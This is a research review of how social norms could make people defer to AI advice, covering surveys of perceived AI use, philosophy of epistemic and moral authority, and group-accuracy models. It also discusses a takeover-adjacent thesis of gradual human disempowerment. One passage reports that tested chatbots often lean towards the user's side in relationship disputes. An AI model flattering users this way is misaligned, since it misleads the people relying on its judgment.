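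Other people's blame may also depend on custom. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 participants. People usually judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person. This bias shrank or disappeared when participants learned that algorithms conventionally made the decisions in question. When asked who should make such decisions in future, participants were even biased against people who had made mistakes.

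Of these findings, the last comes closest to showing a penalty for deciding without AI. If asking a chatbot became customary, Ruth's friends might forgive her for following its bad advice, but if she decided without it and chose badly, they might tell her not to trust her own judgment again. In the study by Kornowicz and colleagues, by contrast, participants whose consultant asked a person felt little extra regret when everyone else used AI. People may therefore start blaming others for ignoring AI before they feel they were wrong to ignore it themselves.

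### Students who think others approve

The best evidence on approval comes from a survey rather than an experiment. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) analysed answers from 229 undergraduates at a large American university. They asked whether the students intended to use chatbots for learning, and what the students felt that people such as classmates and teachers expected of them ("subjective norms").

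Students who felt more social support for using AI (subjective norms) intended to use it more, but mostly because they also viewed it more favorably. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, subjective norms had a link of 0.58 with trust and 0.56 with enjoyment. Their direct link with intention was only 0.09, which could be due to chance, while the indirect links through trust, enjoyment and other beliefs added up to 0.48. Pitts and Motamedi mention a Dutch study that did find a direct link between social influence and students' use of AI.

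If approval causes trust, people could stop noticing the social pressure on them. A student who first tried a chatbot because her friends approved might come to trust it and later say that she uses it because it is helpful. She would then keep using it even if her friends changed their minds, so in Bicchieri's terms, a norm would have become a habit.

But the survey can't establish that approval comes first. Students who like chatbots may assume that others like them too, or may choose friends who do. Trust and usefulness overlapped so much in the answers that their separate effects are hard to estimate. The students also reported their intentions, which people don't always act on.

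### What researchers have tested for AI advice

Several of the theory's predictions have support from studies of AI or other algorithms. The predictions about sudden change come from elsewhere.

| Prediction | Best evidence | Tested on AI or algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| People use an algorithm more when they know that others do | Alexander and colleagues; Judek | Yes, with real choices |
| Using AI brings less extra regret when it is customary | Bogard and Shu; Kornowicz and colleagues | Yes, partly in imagined situations |
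| People judge an algorithm's mistakes less harshly when it is customary | Tariq and colleagues | Yes |
| Approval leads people to use AI | Pitts and Motamedi | Only as a correlation |
| A committed minority can overturn a practice | Centola and colleagues | No, borrowed from a naming game |
| A small change in people's thresholds can decide how far a practice spreads | Granovetter; Macy and Evtushenko | No, borrowed from theory and simulations |
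| People start to reveal hidden use once enough others are open about it | The worked model | No |

To look for a tipping point, researchers could tell different workers that different shares of their colleagues, from 10% to 90%, openly ask AI before making decisions, and see whether AI use jumps at some level. To separate the wish for approval from learning, they would have to make some workers' choices visible to colleagues and keep others' private. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment designed to test a threshold model as people's preferences gradually change, so a similar test for AI advice seems feasible. That test should record separately whether workers ask the AI and whether they adopt its answer.

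## Do people know what others do and approve of?

People often misjudge both what others do and what others approve of. Students seem to overestimate how many of their peers use AI, while people in other studies underestimate how favourably others view it. Most of these studies compare people's guesses with what others report about themselves, so some apparent mistakes may arise because people hide their AI use. No study seems to have measured such beliefs about asking AI for advice on personal decisions.

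Social norms depend on what people believe about others, so a false belief can sustain or hinder a norm just as a true one can.

### Students who felt alone in their doubts

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think or do. The best-known example comes from Prentice and Miller's (1993) surveys of drinking at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of the surveys, describes how 132 undergraduates rated their own comfort with campus drinking and that of the average student on an 11-point scale. They rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student. They couldn't all be right, because the average student's comfort is the average of their own ratings.

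The same pattern appeared in a second survey, of 242 students, which also asked about friends and changed the order of the questions. In a third survey, 94 students gave their views on a ban on beer kegs. Those who wrongly thought their views differed from other students' views tended to do less about the issue and to feel more alienated from the university.

The mistake can sustain itself. A student at a party sees the others drinking but can't see that they are uneasy, so she drinks too, which reinforces their impression that everyone is comfortable. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) recounts how the economist Timur Kuran extended the idea to politics in 1995. A regime that most people privately oppose can last for years and then collapse suddenly once they discover how many others oppose it.

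People could misjudge their colleagues' views on consulting AI in either direction. If each person thinks the others insist on consulting a chatbot, the group may keep up a practice that none of them wants. If they all approve of it but each thinks the others would laugh, they will do it in secret.

### Guesses about how many people use AI

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a survey of 634 students at Middlebury College in Vermont from December 2024 to February 2025. On average, the students guessed that 65.2% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. The actual rate was 61.6%, counting everyone who reported using it at least a few times a month.

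That looks like a small overestimate, but the size and even the direction of the error depend on what students took "regularly" to mean. If they took it to mean weekly, their guess was 28 points too high, because about 37% of them used AI at least a few times a week. If they counted any use, it was 17 points too low, because 82.5% had used AI during the semester. The paper's breakdown by frequency adds up to 59% for monthly use, not 61.6%.

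The comparison figure is itself self-reported. If one in six of the students who said they used AI less than monthly were hiding heavier use, the overestimate would disappear. An independent survey by the student newspaper found a similar rate of use (85.2%), but it also relied on self-reports.

The gap between students' own reported AI use and their guesses about their peers' use was much wider at the University of Chicago, at about 30 points. Besides shame, the researchers considered whether AI use might be easy to notice on campus. One student told them that a small group relies on it for coursework and "leads some students to assume most are using it" (The Hechinger Report).

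How much people conceal is hard to establish. Ling, Kale and Imas point out in *Underreporting of AI use* that surveys of the same setting can disagree by up to 40 percentage points. Researchers can get round this problem with a list experiment. They give two groups the same list of statements, add a sensitive one to the second group's list, and ask everyone only how many are true of them. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies, without anyone admitting to it. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* quotes a study of undergraduates in which this method found almost three times as much cheating with AI as direct questions did. Students have more reason to hide cheating than ordinary use, so the same multiple wouldn't apply to the Middlebury figures, but even a little concealment would change them.

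Outside education, *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 765 Americans saw examples of AI that altered people's text, voice or video. Participants who rated how likely they were to use such tools gave an average of 40 on a 100-point scale, while those who rated how likely other people were to use them gave an average of 71. A British survey of 477 people also found a large gap between the two ratings.

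Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use, but they did not measure anyone's actual use. Participants may have underestimated their own future use. A participant could also have rated use by "others" as very likely because she was sure somebody would use the tools. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, notes that the researchers left "others" undefined and collected the data in 2021 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release.

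### Strangers and friends

By contrast, Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, conclude that people underestimate how many others use chatbots for messages. In November 2024, they surveyed 647 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Participants guessed that 42.4% of the US population had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but 45.7% of the participants had done so in the past two weeks alone.

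This is poor evidence that people underestimate the public's use, because the participants weren't typical of the public. In the previous two weeks, 72% of them had used a chatbot for some purpose, whereas only 33% of adults in Pew's August 2024 survey had ever used one. If Pew's figure is roughly right, a guess of 42.4% for messages alone was too high.

Participants guessed that only 34.0% of the people close to them had ever written messages this way, 8.4 points below their guess for the public. This gap doesn't depend on the previous comparison. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may not want to believe that their friends' kind words came from a chatbot. But participants may also have known their friends' habits fairly well and overestimated use among strangers, whom they knew about only from news stories.

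People also seem not to apply their general beliefs about AI use to individuals. Each participant read a message from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. When the researchers didn't mention AI, participants thought as well of Alex as when they knew he had written every word. When participants learned that a chatbot might have written the whole message, their ratings implied only about a 19% chance that it had. They may have been giving Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing a friend of using AI is worse than being fooled.

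### Use and approval

What people think of AI is a separate question from how many use it. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 761 more. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less inclined to adopt it themselves. The effects were medium-sized and came partly from participants' views of how well using AI would work out and how risky it was, so people seem to treat others' opinions as evidence about AI as well as a source of pressure.

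However, people can have a positive attitude to AI without approving of someone who relies on it. Ruth's colleagues could admire chatbots and still think less of her for asking one whether to take a job. The studies also measured only intentions to adopt AI.

| Study | What people judged | Their guess | Comparison | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Peers who regularly use AI for schoolwork | 65.2% | 61.6% report monthly use or more | Slightly too high |
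| University of Chicago | Whether peers use AI | About 90% | About 60% report using it | Too high |
| Purcell and colleagues, US | Likelihood of others using AI in communication | 71 out of 100 | 40 out of 100 for oneself | Too high |
| Zhu and Molnar | Americans who have ever used a chatbot for messages | 42.4% | 45.7% of participants in two weeks | Too low, but probably too high for the real public |
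| Zhu and Molnar | Close others who have done so | 34.0% | The same 45.7% | Too low if friends resemble participants |
| *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* | How positive others are about AI | Below others' own answers | Others' own answers | Too low |

Most of these results are compatible if people think that AI use is widespread and that others disapprove of it. Purcell and colleagues found something similar. Each extra point of acceptability went with 0.78 points more expected use when participants judged their own use, and 0.34 points more when they judged other people's, so participants expected others to use the tools even where they themselves thought it unacceptable. People who think AI use is common but disapproved of have a reason to use it and a reason to keep quiet about it, which fits the concealment that researchers have found among students and office workers.

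The remaining differences may arise because some AI use is easier to see. A student sees ChatGPT open on a classmate's laptop, but a friend's message looks the same whether or not a chatbot helped write it. If this explanation is right, people will overestimate AI use where it is visible and overlook it where it is not. No study has tested this by comparing the two kinds of use among the same people.

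Guesses can also go out of date. *Students still think they write better than GenAI* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found that 84% of students at an unnamed American university used AI at least weekly in spring 2026, more than double the Middlebury rate a year earlier. The universities may differ, but a guess of 65% would now probably be too low.

### Why mistakes last longer in strict cultures

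Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, use a mathematical model to show how such gaps open and close. They compare "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who depart from them, with "loose" ones, which tolerate more variety. Each person in the model can support a new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of:

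u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx

Here b is the benefit of the new norm and c is the cost of taking a side. The person's own attitude is y, which runs from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new), and ỹ is what she believes the average attitude is. k₁ is how much she cares about her own view, and k₂ is how much she cares about other people's. In tight cultures, k₁ is smaller and k₂ is larger.

Suppose the new norm is asking AI openly, and Ruth is moderately in favour (y = 0.5). Let b and c both be 0.2, so that they cancel out. With invented weights of 0.8 and 0.2, asking openly is worth this much to her:

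| Culture | She thinks others disapprove (ỹ = −0.5) | She thinks others approve (ỹ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose (k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Tight (k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.8) | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Staying silent is worth 0. In the loose culture, Ruth asks openly even if she thinks others disapprove, and her colleagues learn from seeing her do it. In the tight culture, she keeps quiet, so colleagues who secretly agree with her learn nothing and keep quiet too.

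People in tight cultures also revise their beliefs more slowly, because they know that public behaviour is a poor guide to what others think. If people corrected 20% of their remaining error each round in a loose culture and 5% in a tight one, after ten rounds 11% of the original error would remain in the loose culture and 60% in the tight one.

In loose cultures, private attitudes change so fast that beliefs about others fall behind, and the gap between the two at first grows larger than in tight cultures before it closes. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because people change their own minds sooner than they notice that others have changed theirs. A survey taken when the gap is widest could find more pluralistic ignorance in a loose culture, as one study of climate attitudes in 55 countries did. This makes the model hard to refute with a single survey, since finding either more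 or less pluralistic ignorance in loose cultures could fit some stage of the process.

Gavrilets and colleagues used theory to choose how the weights depend on tightness and have not yet calibrated them with data from different cultures. They also assume that everyone can observe the group's average behaviour, which fits AI poorly because people often use it alone, in private chats. They leave out news coverage and algorithms that magnify some opinions, which matter here because people hear about AI constantly.

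### What happens when people learn the truth

Gavrilets and colleagues recommend publicising the benefits of the new practice in loose cultures and making it safer to speak up in tight ones, for example through anonymity or legal protection. Ruth's example suggests that news of others' approval could also have a large effect in a tight culture, where it changes −0.3 to 0.5 if she believes it. She might believe an anonymous poll of her colleagues even if she wouldn't believe their public statements.

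In research outside AI that *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* reviews, including a 2020 study of gender norms, telling people what others privately think quickly changed their behaviour. The evidence on student drinking is less firm. The Hechinger Report says that fewer American students reported drinking heavily after colleges began to publicise that most students drink in moderation. That account relies on reports from some public health officials, and students who have just heard that heavy drinking is unusual may be less willing to admit to it.

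For AI, accurate information could weaken an emerging norm or strengthen it, depending on which mistake people were making. Students who learned that fewer of their peers used AI than they thought would feel less pressure to keep up. People who learned that others approved of AI use more than they thought would have less reason to hide their own, and open use could then spread past a tipping point. Contractor and Reyes argue that correcting an overestimate would protect students if AI undermines their skills, but would slow a useful change if AI helps them learn.

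In *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) planned an Australian trial that may provide some evidence. They would ask 200 university students to guess how many of their peers used AI and how many thought it morally acceptable, with bonuses for the most accurate guesses. They would then give half of another 300 students accurate information about their peers and compare the two halves' planned use of AI, willingness to pay for a training course and views on using AI secretly.

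However, the information concerns how much employers value AI skills, so the trial won't show what happens when students learn the truth about one another. The researchers planned to finish in December 2025. The trial's registry entry, last updated that November, contains no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

### Nobody has asked about personal decisions

Researchers have asked students about other students, and *Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) examines what university students and teachers predict about each other's use of AI. The closest evidence on personal life is Zhu and Molnar's work on messages. But having a chatbot polish a thank-you note is different from asking it whether to leave a job or a husband, and people could easily think that many others do the first but few do the second.

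Eriksson and colleagues asked Americans only for their own views on following AI's advice, so nobody can tell whether people overestimate or underestimate the disapproval they would face.

A survey could fill this gap with a few more questions. It would ask people whether they consulted an AI before their last big personal decision, whether they followed its advice without weighing the reasons themselves, and whether they approve of doing each. It would then pay them to guess accurately how their friends and the general public had answered. Most people consult chatbots alone and needn't tell anyone, so they would probably underestimate how many of their friends reported using AI, unless those friends had also hidden their use from the survey.

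## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

Deferring to an AI is reasonable when a person has good evidence that it answers a given kind of question more reliably than she does, and no sign that it has missed something important. Some narrow tools, such as well-tested software for reading medical scans, nearly meet this standard. Chatbots that give advice about morality, taste and relationships mostly fall short, either because nobody knows how often they are right or because they lack relevant facts. Even a reliable AI can make a group worse at finding the right answer if everyone defers to it.

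### The case for following a better adviser

Suppose Ruth has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about pensions. She would get 60 right by herself, and an AI would get 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 42 questions, and the AI will be right on 36 of those. Ruth scores 90 if she always accepts the AI's answer. If she overrules it on a random half of the disagreements, she corrects three of its mistakes but adds 18 of her own, so her score falls to 75. Overruling the AI helps only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right.

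The philosopher Linda Zagzebski turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of authority in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). An epistemic authority is someone whose beliefs a person has good reason to adopt as her own. Zagzebski modelled the theory on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, and it makes two main claims:

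- The authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons for or against that belief (pre-emption).
- A person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

In a review of *Epistemic Authority*, Baril points out a further condition, that the reason to believe an authority doesn't depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person deferring to it would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite. Someone who follows a chatbot only when she likes its answer isn't treating it as an authority.

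Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that an authority replaces all of a person's own reasons only on questions within its scope, and that those reasons still support other beliefs. Ruth could let a pension calculator settle which scheme pays more and still decide for herself how much the difference matters.

Arnon Keren, who also defends pre-emption, doubts that an authority's better record is enough to justify it. He points out that someone who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also call a question unsettled, and that people should defer to that judgment as well. That reply works only for advisers who admit when they are unsure, and Lange argues that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt.

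Other philosophers object to pre-emption itself. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, thinks the theory goes most clearly wrong when a person and the authority already agree. If Ruth had correctly worked out that her new pension would be worse, and an AI then agreed, pre-emption would require her to believe it only because the AI did. She would lose her own good reasons without gaining anything she needed. Lackey, in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

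### Can an AI be an authority?

Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities, so an AI doesn't need beliefs or intentions to qualify. But her argument for trusting other people doesn't extend to AI. She argues that because people trust their own faculties, they should, to be consistent, trust others whose faculties are similar. A chatbot has no human senses or emotions, so the case for deferring to it has to rest on its track record.

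Some philosophers deny that a good record is enough to make deference reasonable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025) argues, against the philosopher Rico Hauswald, that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) quote a description of the majority view that present-day AI agents don't meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

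Whether an AI can be held accountable seems to be the wrong test for whether to believe it. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable either, and that is no reason to doubt the temperature it shows. Accountability matters more when someone has to answer for a mistake, as a doctor does after following bad advice from an AI.

Lange proposes a more practical rule. A user should defer by default to a system with a proven record, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

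1. The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange presents this as an alternative to pre-emption because the user keeps weighing her own reasons. But under the rule, she should defer when none of the four situations applies, so in those cases the rule is hard to distinguish from Zagzebski's view. The two differ mainly in how actively the user has to check for problems.

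Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice failures. He thinks narrow medical imaging tools come closest when they have gone through rigorous clinical testing. Almog's freelancers were in a similar position, since they knew their AI was right 85% of the time. Ruth has no such figure for a chatbot's advice about whether to take a job.

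People may defer to an AI without good reason. Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, reports a user study in which trust in automation was a primary factor in how much authority people granted an AI. This trust can be well founded, but it can also come from fluent answers or good experiences with a different sort of question. Lange adds that users may wrongly assume that a successful AI has already taken their own reasons into account.

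### Moral questions

On moral questions, being right may not be enough. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses objections to relying on other people's moral views, including that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments. According to Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Hills sees this understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions.

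Suppose a chatbot correctly tells Ruth that it would be wrong to take a job that means seeing less of her children. If she simply believes it, she may do the right thing but be unable to explain to her husband why it is right. She also wouldn't know whether the same answer holds for a job with shorter hours, or once the children are older. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one, as Ruth would through the chatbot.

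In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people ought to minimise the risk of doing wrong when other things are equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. If Ruth has a 60% chance of judging correctly and an expert has a 90% chance, relying on her own judgment raises the risk of wronging her family from 10% to 40%. Her children would take little comfort in knowing that she had reached the wrong answer by her own reasoning.

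Hills's and Enoch's positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, suggests that a person might almost always do best to defer when finding the answer alone would be burdensome, even though reaching it without deferring would have been better still. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) likewise argues that depending on reliable moral testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. This seems right. Ruth misses what Hills describes when she defers, but she may sometimes have to accept that loss for the reasons Enoch gives.

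But Enoch's argument depends on Ruth being able to identify a moral expert, and it is hard to see how she could establish that a chatbot is one. No later test can show whether its moral advice was right. She could check its answers against moral judgments she already trusts, but she would be relying on her own judgment to certify it. Zagzebski thinks people can recognise the wisest among them, such as Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, but a chatbot, unlike them, has led no life by which Ruth could judge it.

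A chatbot can still help people understand moral questions. Zagzebski accepts that nobody can acquire moral understanding just by taking an authority's word, but says others can help with it. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than mainly deferential. A chatbot that asked Ruth what she owed her family and tested her answers might meet much of Hills's objection. Merely adding reasons to a verdict might not, since in experiments a bare recommendation often swayed people as much as one with reasons.

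### Questions of taste

Many philosophers of art accept some version of the acquaintance principle, which says that a person can properly judge an artwork's aesthetic value only if she has experienced it herself. If Ruth has only read a chatbot's account of a film, she would mislead her friends by calling the film beautiful without saying she hadn't seen it.

One reply is that people can know about beauty from others. It is reasonable to believe that some lost Greek paintings were beautiful, because people who saw them said so. A defender of the principle can answer that this is only a belief about the paintings, and that appreciating them would require seeing them. Even if that is right, before watching a film Ruth only needs a reason to expect that she will enjoy it, and a recommendation can provide one.

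Someone choosing a film can check an AI's advice more easily than someone facing a moral question, because she finds out the same evening whether she liked the film. After 20 recommendations, she can judge the AI by its record. The MovieLens study suggests that such a record will often favour her own judgment, since members predicted their ratings better than the recommenders did. It may be sensible for her to let an AI narrow thousands of films to five and then choose among them herself. A mistake only means a dull evening, so deferring now and then needs little justification.

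### Relationships and the missing side

An adviser can reason well about a quarrel and still be unreliable, because it usually hears from only one of the people involved. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot can correctly say who is in the wrong 90% of the time when it reads a complete account. Ruth tells it about a quarrel with her husband. If his account would reverse the correct verdict in three quarrels out of ten, a chatbot that hears only hers will be right about 66% of the time.

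Lange's fourth condition doesn't fully deal with this problem. Under it, Ruth should hold back from deferring when *she* has reasons that the AI didn't consider, but here her husband has them. She may believe that she has told the whole story. The chatbot may also lean towards her side, as the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often did.

Friends who have heard only Ruth's side have the same weakness. But a friend who knows her husband can say that the story doesn't sound like him, and a couples' counsellor can ask him for his side. A chatbot could do better if he wrote his own account for it, or if it told Ruth how a different account from him would change its answer.

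Deferring to an AI is more reasonable on questions that don't depend on the other person's side of the story. If Ruth asks a chatbot about problems with her partner, she might take its word on how to book a counsellor or what a mortgage agreement says about separation. She has much less reason to let it decide whether he is selfish or whether she should leave him.

### When everyone follows the same adviser

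Advice that makes each person more accurate can make a group less accurate. Suppose 101 people choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because a wrong result would require at least 51 separate mistakes. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

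Now suppose all 101 follow one adviser that is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 90%, because when the adviser is wrong, everyone is wrong and the vote can't correct the mistake.

Some people can defer without making the group less accurate. The table shows what happens if some follow the adviser and the rest decide independently.

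| People who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

A few followers make the group slightly more accurate, because the adviser is more accurate than they are and the others can still outvote them when it is wrong. If 30 people follow a mistaken adviser, 51 of the other 71 must be right to outvote them, which happens only about 3% of the time. Fewer than a third of the group can therefore remove nearly all the benefit of voting.

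The result depends on the numbers and reverses in several cases:

- In a small group, the adviser wins. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time have a majority that is right only 75% of the time, and it takes about 40 people to match the adviser's 90%.
- An adviser that is right more than 98% of the time beats even the group of 101.
- If each person is right only 45% of the time, voting makes things worse, and the majority is right about 16% of the time.
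- If people tend to make the same mistakes, voting corrects fewer of them. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth because something misleads them all. They still average 60%, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time.

That last case is probably common, since people who read the same news or went to the same schools share many mistakes. The advantage of real groups over a good adviser is therefore probably smaller than the first example suggests. People can also defer without losing so much. If the group divides evenly among three advisers that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But popular chatbots learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap.

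The example also assumes that the group acts on a vote, but Ruth alone decides whether to take her job. When 101 people each face a private decision like hers, an average of about 91 will choose correctly if they follow the adviser, compared with 61 if they don't. The group's loss matters most for juries, committees, elections and scientific debates, where people rely on one another to catch mistakes.

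Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that a group's rationality depends on having members who understand why its beliefs are justified, and that passing on reliable information isn't enough. If everyone at a hospital could repeat an AI's diagnosis but nobody could explain it, they would struggle to notice when the AI had stopped being reliable. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also distinguish the effect on shared knowledge from the effect on each user, and argue that AI systems should meet both individual and collective standards.

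Voting creates a conflict between private and common interest, the kind that social norms resolve in Bicchieri's account. Each member can improve her own answer by following the AI, and her vote alone will rarely change the result. But if all the members follow it, the majority becomes less reliable. A group like this may need a norm that members form their own view before they look at the AI's.

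### Deferring because others expect it

People may follow an AI because they have evidence that it is usually right, or because their employer will blame them if they don't. Both can be good reasons to act on its advice, but only the first is a reason to believe it. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may sensibly order another scan after an AI raises an alarm, even if she thinks the alarm is false.

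Baril criticises Zagzebski's argument for trusting other people by imagining someone who trusts herself because she will get a cupcake if she does. The cupcake gives her no reason to trust someone else, even if his faculties are just like hers. Praise or a promotion for following an AI is a similar reward. It can make agreeing with the AI worthwhile without making the AI any more likely to be right.

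Other people's deference to an AI can be evidence that it is reliable. If 50 people in an office have checked an AI's answers and kept using it, a new employee who knows this has learned something about its record and could reasonably defer to it too. If each of the 50 started because the others had, their number adds almost nothing to what the first one knew. The two offices would look the same to a new employee, who could be badly mistaken to follow the crowd in the second.

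Ruth can ask herself whether she would still accept the AI's answer if nobody would ever find out. If she wouldn't, she is probably deferring to her colleagues' expectations more than to the AI. Such expectations can also gain an adviser many more followers without any new evidence that it deserves them. In the example of the 101 voters, going from 10 followers to 30 removes nearly all of the majority's advantage, even though each new follower has become more accurate.

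## How could the norm make giving up control feel natural?

If people expected one another to ask an AI and to explain any decision to ignore it, they could give up control over many decisions in steps that each seemed ordinary. Some of these steps have already happened in particular workplaces and public services. The evidence that people lose skills is mixed, and AI advice seems to make them more confident, not less. The whole process is a plausible risk, but no study has followed a group through it.

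### What the theory says about culture

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state mostly serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, companies and governments could keep running with less reason to care what people want. Each might replace people simply because AI was cheaper or better, so this could happen without any AI seizing power.

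Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They compare its development to biological evolution, in which some variants spread and others die out. Until now, an idea has needed people to pass it on. Useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideologies spread too, but a community ruined by one could no longer pass it on. AI could remove that limit, because it can create, choose and spread ideas without people.

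Little of this concerns deference, though three short passages come close. Kulveit and colleagues expect that avoiding AI will put people at a disadvantage once much of social life takes place through it, and that people may need AI to take part in some of culture, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system. They imagine AI companions becoming people's advisers, coworkers and therapists. They also suggest that politicians may ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing law is, while formally making the decisions themselves.

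In most of the paper, people lose influence because AI replaces them. The politicians in its example keep their jobs and still vote, but because they defer to an AI, their own judgment no longer affects the law. A norm of deference could therefore reduce people's influence without replacing anyone, and economic figures such as workers' share of national income wouldn't reveal the loss.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how private chats could contribute to the larger process. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before facing it from AI systems working alone. If the humans on these teams let AI make their value judgments, and the teams still outperform people working without AI, more and more important work will reflect values that aren't the workers' own. This is a hypothesis, and the study's ratings of Claude conversations don't test it.

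### The argument in five steps

Neither paper explains how a social norm would lead people to give up control, but the argument can be laid out in five steps. In the table, "shown" means the step has direct evidence from at least one real setting. "Suggestive" means the evidence is indirect, mixed or from a different kind of decision, and "conjectural" means nobody seems to have tested the step.

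| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People ask AI by default before they decide | Suggestive at work, conjectural for personal decisions |
| People who decide otherwise have to justify themselves | Shown at a few employers, conjectural in private life |
| People lose practice or confidence in deciding alone | Suggestive for practice, conjectural for confidence |
| Institutions take the AI's input for granted | Suggestive |
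| No single moment feels like a transfer of control | Conjectural |

A chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If the first of five steps had a 70% chance of happening, and each later step had a 70% chance of following the one before, all five would happen only about 17% of the time. But people could lose control even if one of the steps failed. For example, someone who still has the skill to decide alone, but never does because she would have to explain herself, has lost some control.

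The evidence for the first two steps comes mostly from the workplace. About half of American adults use a chatbot, but only around one in six seem to have ever taken a large personal decision to an AI, so asking is far from the default in private life. At Shopify, teams must show that AI can't do a job before they can hire someone to do it, so the burden of justification has already moved there. Mock jurors also blamed radiologists more for missing something when an AI had found it. In a decision like Ruth's, friends might ask why she turned down a good salary, but there is no comparable evidence that they would ask why she hadn't consulted a chatbot.

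### Do people lose practice?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people do worse without AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes. In the first of three experiments, Americans worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot beside the problems, which had been given the answers, and the other group had no help. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

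The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's skill before anyone had access to AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in problems skipped (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In their third experiment, on reading comprehension, they report finding the same pattern as in the first.

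How people used the chatbot may matter more than whether they had one. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost as many as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the people who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

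These experiments show that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. They don't show that AI destroys a skill people already have, because the group without AI had more practice.

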